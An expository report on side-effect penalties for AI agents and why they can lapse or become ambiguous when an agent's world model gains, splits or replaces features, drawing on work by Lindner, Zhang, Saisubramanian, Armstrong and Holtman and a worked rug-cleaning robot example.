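# Keeping side-effect penalties valid when an AI agent's world model changes

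## Side-effect penalties and the features they are written in

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact regularizer, is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent disturbs things that people want left alone. Designers use it because they can usually say what a robot should achieve but can hardly list everything it should leave as it was. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward that a designer has in mind into a part for the task and a part for the environment. The environment part is easier to get wrong because it has to cover whatever can happen beyond the task. Designers use a penalty on large changes as a rough substitute for it, reasoning that people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves.

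An agent can apply a penalty only to things in its world model. If it later adopts a better model with different things in it, the old penalty may no longer refer to anything.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, illustrate this dependence with a robot that must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. There is a rug on the way. The robot's model includes everything that affects speed, such as the robot's location and how long each move takes, but the designers overlooked that pushing a box across a rug dirties it. The robot plans correctly for the model it has, so it takes the short route and dirties the rug.

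The dirt on the rug is a *side effect*, a change an agent makes to its environment that its task did not call for. The robot's *world model* is its internal description of what exists, what state it is in and how actions change it. In most of the work described here, the world model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The *ontology* is the set of things and variables the model uses to describe the world, and a *feature* is one of those variables, such as the robot's position. In a *factored MDP*, a state is a list of feature values. The agent therefore plans as if two situations with the same feature values were identical, even if the rug is clean in one and filthy in the other.

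Suppose that the designers repair the model by adding a yes/no feature, "rug dirty", and that the robot learns a penalty of 5 for making it true. "Rug dirty" is now a *protected variable*, a feature whose change the penalty is meant to discourage. To use invented numbers, suppose the route over the rug takes 8 steps, the route around it takes 11, and the robot picks the route with the lowest total of steps plus penalties. Without the penalty, it crosses the rug. With the penalty, crossing totals 13, so the robot goes around. If the detour took 14 steps, the robot would still cross, because the penalty discourages dirtying the rug but doesn't forbid it. If "rug dirty" is later deleted from the model, the 5 stays in memory but no longer applies to anything.

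### The general form of the penalty

Lindner and colleagues write most of the proposals in the literature as one formula:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d\big(s_t,\ b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)\big)$$

Here *s_t* is the state at time *t*, and *R_spec* is the reward the designer wrote down. The function *b* gives the *baseline*, the state to compare with the actual one, and *d* measures how much the two differ. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily deviation counts relative to success at the task. It usually also has to convert units, for example from an amount of dirt to seconds.

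Two baselines are common. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. In the rug example, let *d* be 1 when the rug is dirty in the actual state but clean in the baseline state, and 0 otherwise, and let λ be 5. Under the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized 5 at every step while the dirt remains. Under the stepwise baseline, it is penalized 5 only once, when it dirties the rug, because from the next step on the rug is dirty in the baseline too, so a penalty "for making the feature true" is a stepwise one.

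The choice of baseline has other consequences, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with two examples. In the first, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Under the inaction baseline, the agent then does best to put the vase back and let it break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive, but it also removes the incentive to undo some harmful actions. In the second example, an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind is going to knock over a vase in the hall. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

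Features enter this formula in two places, the deviation and the baseline. The deviation measure *d* compares two states, which are lists of feature values, so a change in the world that alters no feature adds no penalty, however bad the change is. The baseline depends even more on the model. Nobody observes what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has to compute it by running its world model forward with a null action, using both the model's features and its transition probabilities. A robot whose model includes dust settling on rugs by itself will compute a different baseline from a robot whose model has no dust.

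A new world model can thus change both *d* and *b*, and there is little reason to expect the old λ to suit the new penalty. Designers often choose λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent behaves as they wish. Lindner and colleagues warn that, even with the features held fixed, lowering λ can take the agent directly from doing nothing to doing harm.

### Asking which features may change

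The formula leaves open which features *d* should cover, and one way to find out is to ask a person. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent sorts the features of its model into three sets: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which nobody has told it about. In the paper's example, a robot must cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest path goes over a clean carpet, and the other paths require the robot to move boxes or open a door. The robot knows that its own location and the switch are free. The carpet, boxes and doors are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until a person says otherwise.

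The planner enforces this as a hard constraint. It solves a linear programme whose variables *x(s, a)* give the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and it sets *x(s, a)* to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. In the general formula, the baseline is the starting state and λ is effectively infinite. Zhang and colleagues mention that a heavy penalty on unsafe states could have the same effect.

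Answering questions takes a person time, so most of the paper is about choosing which ones to ask. The robot first discards features that no sensible plan would change. In the office, one box and one door are out of the way, so moving the box or opening the door would not be worthwhile whatever the person answered. The robot then uses minimax regret to choose a single query about at most *k* of the remaining features. For each candidate query, it finds the largest amount by which another query of the same size could have led to a better plan, and it picks the candidate for which this amount is smallest. Zhang and colleagues give theorems that let the search skip many candidates without missing the best one. They tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. It matched an exhaustive search in query quality and needed less computing time. Its advantage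 over a greedy rule was largest when ten features were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

That method improves on a safe plan the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has no safe plan yet. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists, and it uses a prior probability that each feature is free to keep the expected number of questions low. In one example, two paths lead to the switch. The upper path changes features 1 and 2, and the lower path changes features 1 and 3. The probability of being free is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because both paths change it and a "no" immediately shows that no safe plan exists. Starting with a feature that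 is more likely to be free takes 2.24.

The robot ends up with two lists, one of features it may change and one of features it may not. The 2020 paper says that the feature representation "is given to the robot and understood by the human". The cautious default, which treats unknown features as locked, covers only features that are in the model but that nobody has said anything about. A feature missing from the model belongs to none of the three sets, so the box-pushing robot in its original state could not lock the cleanliness of the rug or ask about it.

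### Learning a penalty from feedback

The other approach is to fit a penalty to people's reactions to what the robot does or might do. In the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot collects data about side effects, trains a predictor that extends those data to situations it has not encountered, and then plans again with the predicted penalty added to its model.

The robot first works out the best result it can get on its task. Then, among plans that fall short of that result by no more than a fixed amount, called the slack, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted penalty. The penalty is therefore not weighted by λ and subtracted. When the harm is avoidable, an algorithm computes the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid it. The algorithm solves the task once as it stands and once with every harmful action disabled, then takes the difference between the two best results.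 With the invented path lengths used earlier, and ignoring discounting, the slack would be 3 steps.

The feedback came in several forms, all simulated:

- the exact penalty for randomly chosen pairs of a state and an action;
- approval or disapproval of such pairs, in a strict version that rejects every side effect and a lenient one that rejects only severe ones;
- corrections, where a person watches the robot and overrules a bad action with a better one;
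- demonstrations, where the robot marks as harmful any action of its own that differs from the person's;
- exploration in a simulator, with the robot departing from its usual plan with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

In the box-pushing experiment, the robot worked on a 15 × 15 grid, in five versions with different locations for the box and the sensitive surfaces. A state had four features: two coordinates, whether the robot was pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Each action cost 1. Pushing the box incurred a penalty of 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another, and none elsewhere. The predictor was a random forest (an average over many decision trees) that took two of the four features as inputs, pushing and surface type. Saisubramanian and colleagues averaged their results over 100 trials.

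Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties for random pairs and strict approval both cut side effects substantially with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it gives no information about mild harm, and demonstrations did not reliably reduce side effects even when there were more of them. A version of the weighted formula that used the learned predictor for the deviation performed poorly at every sample size tested. With a perfect model of the side effects, it sometimes performed nearly as well as an agent that knew all the penalties in advance, so the weak part in that test was the knowledge of what to penalize.

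The penalty this robot learned differs from the "rug dirty" penalty of the opening example because none of the four features describes whether the rug is clean. The robot learned a penalty for *pushing a box while on a certain surface*, which stands in for the dirt because pushing the box there always dirties the rug in this small world. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, an earlier survey of the field, note that penalties of this kind apply when an action is executed, whatever its outcome. If the same robot learned to carry the box and let it drip, it would incur no penalty. So a learned penalty may depend on features that only accompany what people care about, and those features must stay in the model for the penalty to work, just as "rug dirty" must for a hand-written penalty.

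In one variation of the experiment, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type, because a designer who thinks only of the task might well leave it out, and trained the predictor on the pushing feature alone. The robot learned less well and was worse at avoiding side effects. To illustrate why with invented frequencies, suppose that a third of the feedback on pushing concerns each kind of surface. The robot then receives penalties of 0, 5 and 10 for what its model represents as the same act, and a predictor that minimizes squared error predicts the average, 5, for every push. The short route over the rug now has a predicted penalty of 8 × 5 = 40 and the clean detour has one of 11 × 5 = 55, so the penalty favors the route over the rug.

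Of the side-effect research described here, this study comes closest to testing the report's problem, but it covers a related case. The feature was missing from the start of training, so no robot learned a good penalty first and then lost the feature.

Later work has reduced the effort of giving feedback and made the penalties more detailed, but it still gives the learner suitable features. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses both where to ask for feedback and in what format. It groups similar states into clusters and samples more from those where earlier answers showed its predictions to be wrong. It chooses a format by weighing how informative each has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. A classifier sorts each action into no harm, mild harm or severe harm, with penalties of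 0, 5 and 10. In four simulated domains, the method incurred penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. On a navigation task in which some harm was unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal was about 36 for a robot with no penalty, about 49 with this method and 51 for a robot that knew the true penalties.

The features in that navigation task were the type of ground and the presence of a puddle. They allow three combinations: concrete, dry grass and wet grass. Crossing concrete does no harm, dry grass mild harm and wet grass severe harm. The learner in effect has only three values to learn, because someone chose exactly the two features on which the harm depends.

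*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) loosens the requirement somewhat. It considers a self-driving car whose passengers tolerate an occasional fast drive through a puddle but object when such driving makes up more than a quarter of the trip. The car's state contains no count of puddles, so no penalty on single actions can express this objection. The system learns a small controller, with a fixed number of internal nodes, that summarizes the trip so far and predicts how bad the whole trip is. The controller makes up for missing memory but not for missing concepts, because it still relies on a labelling function, supplied with the problem, to identify at each step whether there was a puddle and whether a pedestrian stood near it.

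### The assumption these methods share

In their 2020 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues say that learning from feedback requires an agent state representation "sufficiently rich to learn about NSE" (negative side effects). Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, say that the feature queries of Zhang and colleagues depend on the same assumption. According to the 2020 survey, constraints, learned penalties and penalties for deviating from a baseline also "rely heavily" on how faithful the representation is. Methods that score an agent's ability to pursue other goals or future tasks are, according to the survey, not directly applicable when the agent's representation does not match its environment.

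Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's own proposal avoids the assumption by changing the room instead of the robot's model. A person looks at sample routes from the robot, estimates the damage, and moves or removes the rug if that is worth the trouble. The robot needs no concept of a rug. However, the survey calls the approach unsuitable when the agent's model and policy are frequently updated, presumably because the person rearranges the room to suit the robot's current routes. The 2022 paper's algorithm guarantees only that the damage gets no worse than before. A stronger condition, which the paper calls robust shaping, would keep the damage tolerable under every route within the robot's slack.

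These papers all discuss representations that are too poor at deployment. A representation that is rich enough at deployment but later changes raises the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri) comes close to saying so. It points out that three leading methods have to learn part of their penalty before it works, and that what an agent learns in a development environment may not carry over to the real world. The paper supports this by argument and reports no experiments.

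### Coarse features, and who chooses them

If penalties depend on features, designers might try to choose features that stay valid when the agent's world model changes. The best-known advice comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They observe that everything an agent does or fails to do changes the whole future, because particles end up in different places and the differences compound. A penalty on *any* difference would therefore forbid everything. They propose coarse graining, which means dividing all possible worlds into cells according to the values of chosen variables and ignoring differences within a cell.

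Write *V_w* for the list of values that the chosen variables take in world *w*, *X* for the event that the AI is switched on, and ¬*X* for the event that it stays off. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_{w}\ \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

which is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell. The agent then maximizes *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is a bounded reward for the task and μ plays the part of λ. The baseline here is a probability distribution over worlds in which the AI never ran, so an event that was a toss-up anyway, such as a very close election, hardly counts against it.

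Armstrong and Levinstein advise using millions or billions of broad variables, as diverse as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want to make it impossible for an AI to gain great power without disturbing some of them. Lindner and colleagues fairly summarize the part of this advice about breadth. They warn that overly fine-grained features can lead an agent to base decisions on irrelevant details, so a system that forecasts demand for an online shop should model broad groups of customers rather than each customer separately. But the variables Armstrong and Levinstein propose would do little to protect a rug, because a box-pushing robot can ruin one without affecting variables like these. If the designers add the rug to the list, they are back to naming the things they want to protect.

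Lindner and colleagues raise two objections to coarse features. The first is that coarse variables can be chaotic too. Small actions may eventually alter the weather, and any reasonable set of broad features would reflect the weather. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, considerably weakens this objection, and Lindner and colleagues recommend it as a direction for research. The second objection, which matters more here, is that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own feature representation, because different features would let it better predict the consequences of its actions. In that case, they write, "one would have no control over the granularity of the features".

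Designers also cannot forbid changes to the agent's world model without limiting its ability to predict what its actions will do, which it needs to avoid side effects. Lindner and colleagues reject limits on prediction for that reason. The penalty needs an agent with a good world model, but the search for a better one may remove the features the penalty was written in.

This objection applies in full if the variables are features of the agent's own state, as in the box-pushing experiments. Armstrong and Levinstein instead have the designers pick the variables, and they allow loose definitions. For example, the closing numbers of the stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, which could still be used to sort worlds into cells. The agent therefore doesn't need to keep "stock exchange" as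 a concept, but its model must still assign probabilities to the wire's signal, however the model's features have changed. Both the objection and this reply are supported only by argument.

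## What happens to a penalty when the world model changes

A world model can change in at least five ways. The agent may learn better probabilities for the features it already has, use the model in more situations, add features, split one feature into many, or replace its features with different ones. Some of these changes leave a side-effect penalty working as before. Others make it fall to zero without warning, apply in every state, or become ambiguous, meaning that designers could carry it over to the new model in several ways that lead to different actions.

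### Five kinds of change

A change that only improves the world model's probabilities does the least damage to the penalty. The features stay the same, so the deviation between any two given states does too, but the baseline can still change. Suppose the robot thinks the rug has a 10% chance of getting dirty by evening if the robot does nothing, then learns about the family dog and raises the estimate to 90%. With the earlier invented figures of 8 steps over the rug, 11 around it and a penalty of 5, the expected penalty for crossing falls from 4.5 to 0.5, so the robot stops taking the detour. The penalty is computed correctly both times, and the owner may even agree with the result, but tests run before the robot learned about the dog no longer show how it will behave.

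When the agent uses the same features in more situations, it can compute the penalty there immediately, but the penalty may no longer track the harm. The learned penalty for pushing a box on a certain surface doesn't cover the dirt from a dripping box that the robot carries. In a house with doormats made of the same material, the penalty also applies every time the robot pushes a box in from outside, even though the mats are there to get dirty.

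Adding features to the world model doesn't change the value of the old penalty. If the model keeps "rug dirty" and gains "rug wet", a penalty on dirty rugs is the same in every situation as before. But the new feature may make it less clear what people were objecting to. If every dirty rug in the training data was also wet, they may have minded the water, and the old penalty is zero for a robot that soaks a rug with clean water.

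Splitting a feature causes more trouble for a penalty, because the variable the penalty relies on may disappear. Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, list a series of models of a gas: the ideal gas laws, which treat all gases alike; the van der Waals laws, which allow for differences between gases; models of bouncing atoms; and quantum models. A robot could similarly replace the single variable "dirty" for its rug with a soil level for each small patch. Someone then has to say which patterns of soil count as dirty, and several answers may fit everything people have said so far.

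Until someone does, the outcome depends on how the software treats a missing variable. If it reads "missing" as "no", the penalty is zero everywhere, and the robot's logs show a perfect record. If it compares "missing" with the starting value "clean" and registers a difference, the penalty applies in every state. This is no safer, because a penalty that applies everywhere doesn't steer the robot away from the rug. It raises the cost of each step from 1 to 6, so the route over the rug costs 48 and the detour 66, and the robot crosses the rug. Under the hard constraint that Zhang and colleagues use, the same fault would rule out every state, leaving the robot with no permissible plan.

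The last kind of change is replacement, which leaves an old feature with no counterpart among the new variables. Armstrong's slides also list models of physics as a whole, starting with Aristotle's elements, natural motions and celestial spheres, followed by Newton's forces and masses. Nothing in Newton's mechanics corresponds to a celestial sphere, so a penalty for disturbing one could not be rewritten in terms of force and mass. Writers on AI safety say an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goal is no longer well defined after its model changes. The software faults are the same as with a split feature, but here there may be no sensible rule to replace the old one.

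### Models, refinements and refactorings

Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the proposal to watch the air pressure in Dhaka, has given definitions that make these differences more precise. He wanted them to fit almost any model, whether an MDP, a causal graph or the gas laws. What these have in common is that knowing some facts lets one infer others, at least with some probability. He therefore describes a model by three things:

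$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

*F* is the set of features. Each feature is a label together with the values it can take. The label has no meaning of its own, and temperature and frequency have the same set of values, the positive numbers. *E* is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, *E* excludes speeds close to that of light. *Q*(*E*₁ | *E*₂) is the probability of one set of environments given another. For a gas, *Q* determines the temperature from the pressure, the volume and the amount of substance. *Q* also greatly narrows what the labels could refer to, because only a few quantities in the world are related as the gas laws require.

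Now let *M\** = {*F\**, *E\**, *Q\**} be a new model. To compare it with the old one, Armstrong uses a map *q* from new descriptions of situations to old ones. The map may cover only part of *E\**, written *E\**₀, because the new model may include situations for which the old one had no description. It must reach every environment in *E*, so that nothing the old model could describe is lost, and it may send many new situations to the same old one. In the gas example, the new model adds a feature, the volume taken up by a mole of the molecules, which *q* omits.

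The map also allows a fair comparison of the predictions. To answer an old question with the new model, one translates the question back through *q*:

$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

where *q*⁻¹(*E*₁) is the set of all new situations whose old description is in *E*₁. If these answers are at least as good as the old model's, *M\** is a *refinement* of *M*. Better probabilities, a wider range of situations, added features and split features can all be refinements. So can a replacement, since *q* matches situations and not features. A Newtonian astronomer can say how an Aristotelian would have described a given night sky, even though the Newtonian has no variable for a sphere.

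Armstrong assumes the map is given, but in practice the agent or its designers have to find it. In 2011, Peter de Blanc proposed a way to compute one, using a corridor as an example.

Some changes make a model coarser instead of refining it. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from their robot's features, they merged situations that the fuller model distinguished. No function can map one merged situation back to several old ones, so there is no *q*. An agent that simplifies its model to save memory could cause the same problem by dropping a variable that never helped it with its task. The definitions that follow cover only refinements, although a penalty can fail just as badly when a model gets coarser.

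The next step is to carry over a reward *R*, which may be a penalty with its minus sign. A *refactoring* of *R* is a reward *R\** on the new features that agrees with the original wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

Given *q*, a refactoring always exists. One can compute it for the covered situations by translating each back and looking up the old value, and assign any values to the rest. This freedom causes problems because the new situations are usually the ones that matter.

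Armstrong's *R* depends only on the situation, whereas a side-effect penalty compares the situation with a baseline that comes from *Q*. The penalties may therefore change even if the designer carries over the deviation measure perfectly, as in the dog example. The definition applies cleanly to a side-effect penalty only if *e\** includes the baseline state as well as the actual one.

### Why added features need not cause trouble

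Armstrong's main example, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about sorting objects. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark and are filled with palladium. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark and are filled with vanadium. The first model includes only color and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. A refined model adds shape and whether the object glows.

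The reward now has many refactorings. One could go on counting red objects, or count smooth ones, cubes or dark ones. Any weighted mixture also works:

$$\alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}} + \delta R_{\text{dark}}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta = 1$$

This causes no harm, because all the features occur together in every object that is possible under the model, so all these rewards give the same count. The same holds if the color feature splits into red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue, as long as every rube has one of the two reddish colors and every blegg one of the two bluish ones. Adding or splitting a feature is harmful only when the refactored rewards give different counts for something that can happen.

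This also means that a badly learned reward can pass for a good one. Armstrong gives the example of weights of 1 for being a cube, 0.5 for smooth, 0.5 for dark and −1 for red. The weights add up to 1, so the reward scores every rube correctly even though the weight for red has the wrong sign. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it infers that the object is also a smooth, dark cube and still expects a score of 1. No one would find the mistake until a blue cube that was smooth and dark scored 2.

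Suppose one odd object, a red cube with fur, turns up among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. Counting red objects and counting smooth ones now give different totals, which may seem a real ambiguity. But the same problem arises if the extra object is an ordinary rube. The rule "count red objects, except that one" is still a refactoring, because it agrees with the original in every old situation, yet it gives a different total from "count red objects" once the new rube is included. By that standard, any reward would break as soon as the world contained one more thing or lasted a few seconds longer. Philosophers know this difficulty from Nelson Goodman's invented color word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to other things if they are blue, so every green emerald seen so far has also been grue.

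Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings. Roughly, a natural refactoring agrees closely with the old reward in the old situations and is simple to define from the old reward and the new features, which must also be simple. A new model *splinters* a reward if it allows several natural refactorings that disagree noticeably in some possible situation, or if it allows none. Splitting a feature usually produces several, and a replacement can leave none.

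The definitions of a model, the map and a refactoring are exact, but those of refinement, natural refactoring and splintering are not. Refinement depends on what makes one set of predictions as good as another, which Armstrong leaves to some mixture of accuracy and simplicity. The definition of natural refactoring uses "simple" twice without defining it, and also needs a tolerance for how close the agreement must be. The definition of splintering has all these gaps and needs a second tolerance, for how much disagreement counts. Armstrong acknowledges this and suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of asking for a yes or no. He mentions the length of the shortest computer program as one possible measure of simplicity, but that length depends on the vocabulary. A rule about temperature is short if temperature is a feature and longer if the feature is the divergence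 from some standard temperature.

Preferring simple rules can also lead to mistakes. One reader of Armstrong's definitions imagined a plant that sorts rubes and bleggs but keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The right rule is to sort all of them except those two, but the definition excludes that kind of rule. Similarly, a household may have one old rug that nobody minds getting dirty, and the robot could not identify it by preferring simple rules.

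### Three rules for a dirty rug

The rug shows how this could affect a robot's behavior. All the numbers here are invented. The old model had the yes/no feature "rug dirty" with a penalty of 5. The new one divides the rug into 100 patches, each with a soil level between 0 and 1, and has no "dirty" variable. The training data contain two kinds of case: a rug with no soil at all, which people called clean, and a rug with 60 patches at 0.8, which they called dirty. These are the situations that *q* covers. Three rules for the new penalty seem reasonable:

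- Rule A penalizes any patch above 0.5.
- Rule B penalizes a mean soil level above 0.1.
- Rule C penalizes a stain that a person can see from standing height.

The robot then discovers a route that passes under the sofa and soils 8 hidden patches at 0.9 each. Only rule A fires. Rule B does not because the mean is 8 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.072, and rule C does not because nobody can see the stain.

| Situation | Mean soil | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
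|---|---|---|---|---|
| No soil (training) | 0 | no | no | no |
| 60 patches at 0.8 (training) | 0.48 | fires | fires | fires |
| 8 hidden patches at 0.9 | 0.072 | fires | no | no |
| 1 patch at 0.9 in plain view | 0.009 | fires | no | fires |
| Faint, even dust, every patch at 0.2 | 0.2 | no | fires | no |

If the route under the sofa takes 9 steps, rule A adds a penalty of 5 for a total of 14, and the robot prefers the detour, which totals 11. Rules B and C add no penalty, so the robot goes under the sofa. Averaging the three rules does not remove the need to choose between them, because adding a third of the penalty raises the total only to 10.67 and the robot still goes under the sofa.

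More data of the old kind would not help choose between the three rules, because they all fit spotless rugs and rugs with 60 dirty patches equally well. The choice depends on why someone wants a clean rug. Someone worried about damage to the fibers would choose A, someone who has to wash the whole rug might choose B, and someone expecting guests would choose C. Nobody had to specify their reason while the model had only one word for dirt.

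On Armstrong's definition, whether the new model splinters the penalty depends partly on which other features the model contains. Rules A and B are short when written in terms of patches. Rule C is long, because it requires calculating lines of sight past the furniture, unless the robot already has a feature for what a standing person can see. A robot without that feature might rank C as unnatural and never consider it, even if the owners meant C. The candidate rules therefore depend on the new ontology, and an agent can underestimate the ambiguity as well as overestimate it.

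The owners could settle the question of the sofa by saying what they want, but some side effects can't be settled that way. Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive that has learned from examples of decisions that raised or lowered a company's share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly out of cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes. The shares are now worthless, but the shareholders own the only prototypes and gain status and companionship from them. The share price no longer reflects how well the shareholders have done, and people could try to correct for that by estimating what the bears are worth to their owners and comparing it with the loss on the shares. They would find it much harder to decide whether it was right to make the bears at all, because most people have no settled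 view on that. Armstrong expects even a mostly good plan by a very capable AI to have side effects that people have no settled view on. The AI would have to decide whether to allow them or spend resources on avoiding them, with no old judgment to refactor.

### Why upgrades should be checked against the original cases

An agent may change its model many times, and it would be convenient to check each version only against the one before it. Plain refactorings allow this. If *R*₁ refactors *R* and *R*₂ refactors *R*₁, with maps *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

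$$R_2(e) = R_1(q_2(e)) = R(q_1(q_2(e)))$$

wherever both maps apply, so *R*₂ refactors *R*. Natural refactorings do not chain in this way, as Armstrong shows with a small example.

In the training environment, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, but in the wider world color and shape are independent. The first model represents only color, and people reward it for counting red objects. When it moves into the wider world, still representing only color, the one natural way to extend the reward is to keep counting red objects. Later it gains a feature for shape. Because the previous version counted all red objects, including red eggs, the one natural refactoring still counts red objects. Neither step is ambiguous, but comparing the final model directly with the training environment leaves two natural candidates, counting red objects and counting cubes, and the training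 data favors neither.

The middle version caused the problem. It had no feature for shape, so it had to give red eggs the same value as red cubes. The second check then used that value as if people had stated it.

The rug example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that between the "dirty" feature and the 100 patches, the world model had a single yes/no variable for whether the average soil level was above 0.1. In training, this variable was true exactly when people called the rug dirty, so the penalty transferred to it easily. When the model is upgraded to the 100 patches, only rule B agrees with the yes/no version in every situation. The upgrade therefore passes, and the route under the sofa carries no penalty, without anyone having asked the owners. A check against the two original kinds of case would have shown that rules A and C also fit.

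Armstrong concludes that an AI should look for splintering directly from a model of its training environment. To make this possible, the designer needs the original camera images or other raw records, which the new model can describe afresh. An old log that only says "dirty" is not enough, because the word fits every pattern of soil that people might have called dirty, and the new model cannot recover from it which patches were soiled. With raw records, the check can also use features that nobody had thought of during training. If the AI later learns to detect palladium, and can work out that every rube in the training set contained it, then it can tell that "contains palladium" was already a candidate for what defines a rube.

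Judgments that people make between upgrades should be added to the training cases, unlike values that an intermediate version filled in. If the owners say in the second year that they do mind stains under the sofa, every later version should be checked against that answer too. All this rests on Armstrong's toy example and on argument. No experiment has yet measured how often a chain of upgrades hides an ambiguity in a side-effect penalty.

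### New situations and new features

Armstrong also uses splintering to restate the familiar machine learning problem of systems going wrong on *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. Koen Holtman, whose *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) introduced safety mechanisms for advanced AI systems, considers the link between splintering and this problem weak. His counterexample is an image classifier that learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs to tell the animals apart by color. It fails when given white cats and black dogs, although its features and probabilities are exactly the same as before. Holtman would distinguish going out of distribution, which happens to a system, from splintering, which a learning system does to itself. He suggests that one could instead say splintering has two causes.

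Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might well apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Designers can address unfamiliar situations by improving the agent's surroundings or having the agent detect when those surroundings no longer resemble its training. If the danger is the agent's own learning, they can design the learning system to make the worst changes less likely. He agreed that once a penalty has failed, the remedies, such as switching the agent off, may be much the same. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent could do for itself without being switched off.

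Armstrong has kept to this position. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the host asked him whether his work was about discovering how the world works or just about going somewhere new, and he replied that these are "on a continuum". *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) that Armstrong co-wrote, goes further and describes splintering as features or concepts shifting as the world changes, which puts the cause outside the agent. Armstrong's definitions support the continuum, since a model with the same features and a larger *E* can still be a refinement.

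Holtman's argument is nevertheless stronger for side-effect penalties, because the two causes, a new world model and new surroundings, can occur at different times. A robot may spend years in one house with one rug and then receive a new world model. Its surroundings are still familiar, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not react, and only a check at the time of the upgrade would reveal that "rug dirty" is gone. If a robot instead keeps its model and moves to another house, there is no upgrade at which to run that check, so a designer needs both the check and the detector.

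It is not always obvious which case applies. Holtman points out that in most deep neural networks the set of features never changes, because all the learning goes into the parameters, and that a mathematician can describe any system this way by putting every change into *Q*. Armstrong makes a related point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all possible computer programs as explanations of what it observes. AIXI could move from classical to quantum physics without anything in its algorithm marking the change, because it only ever shifts probability from some programs to others.

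Whether a change to the world model affects a penalty depends on which variables the penalty uses. Further training changes the internal variables a network has learned, but its input channels may stay fixed for its whole life. A penalty defined over the inputs is therefore less vulnerable to changes inside the model than one defined over the internal variables, which is at risk in every round of training. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses the inputs, defining the reward over projected sensor readings.

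## Leaving the penalty in the old model or in the sensors

The simplest way to handle a changed world model is to keep the penalty independent of the new model. Designers can define the penalty in terms of sensor readings, or keep a frozen copy of the old model and use it to compute the penalty.

### Penalties on sensor readings

Holtman generalizes his use of inputs into a design rule that a reward should refer only to a small set of features that every later model keeps. These features should be possible readings of the agent's physical sensors or possible commands to its motors. He considers this already common practice. For example, a system that learns from a reward signal needs only that one input to keep its meaning.

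Suppose the box-pushing robot has a camera and receives a penalty of 5 if the picture taken at the end of the job shows a brown mark on the rug that would not have been there had the robot stayed idle. (The numbers for the rug are again invented.) When a new model replaces the single variable "dirty" with 100 patches of soil, the robot can still compute this penalty, because the new model must also predict pictures. Comparing two predicted pictures also cancels out changes that would have happened anyway, such as the room getting dark in the evening. People can check the predictions against the pictures that later arrive, which they can't do for an internal variable. Holtman relies on such checks, because he treats the loss of a symbol's meaning as a failure of prediction that experiments might expose.

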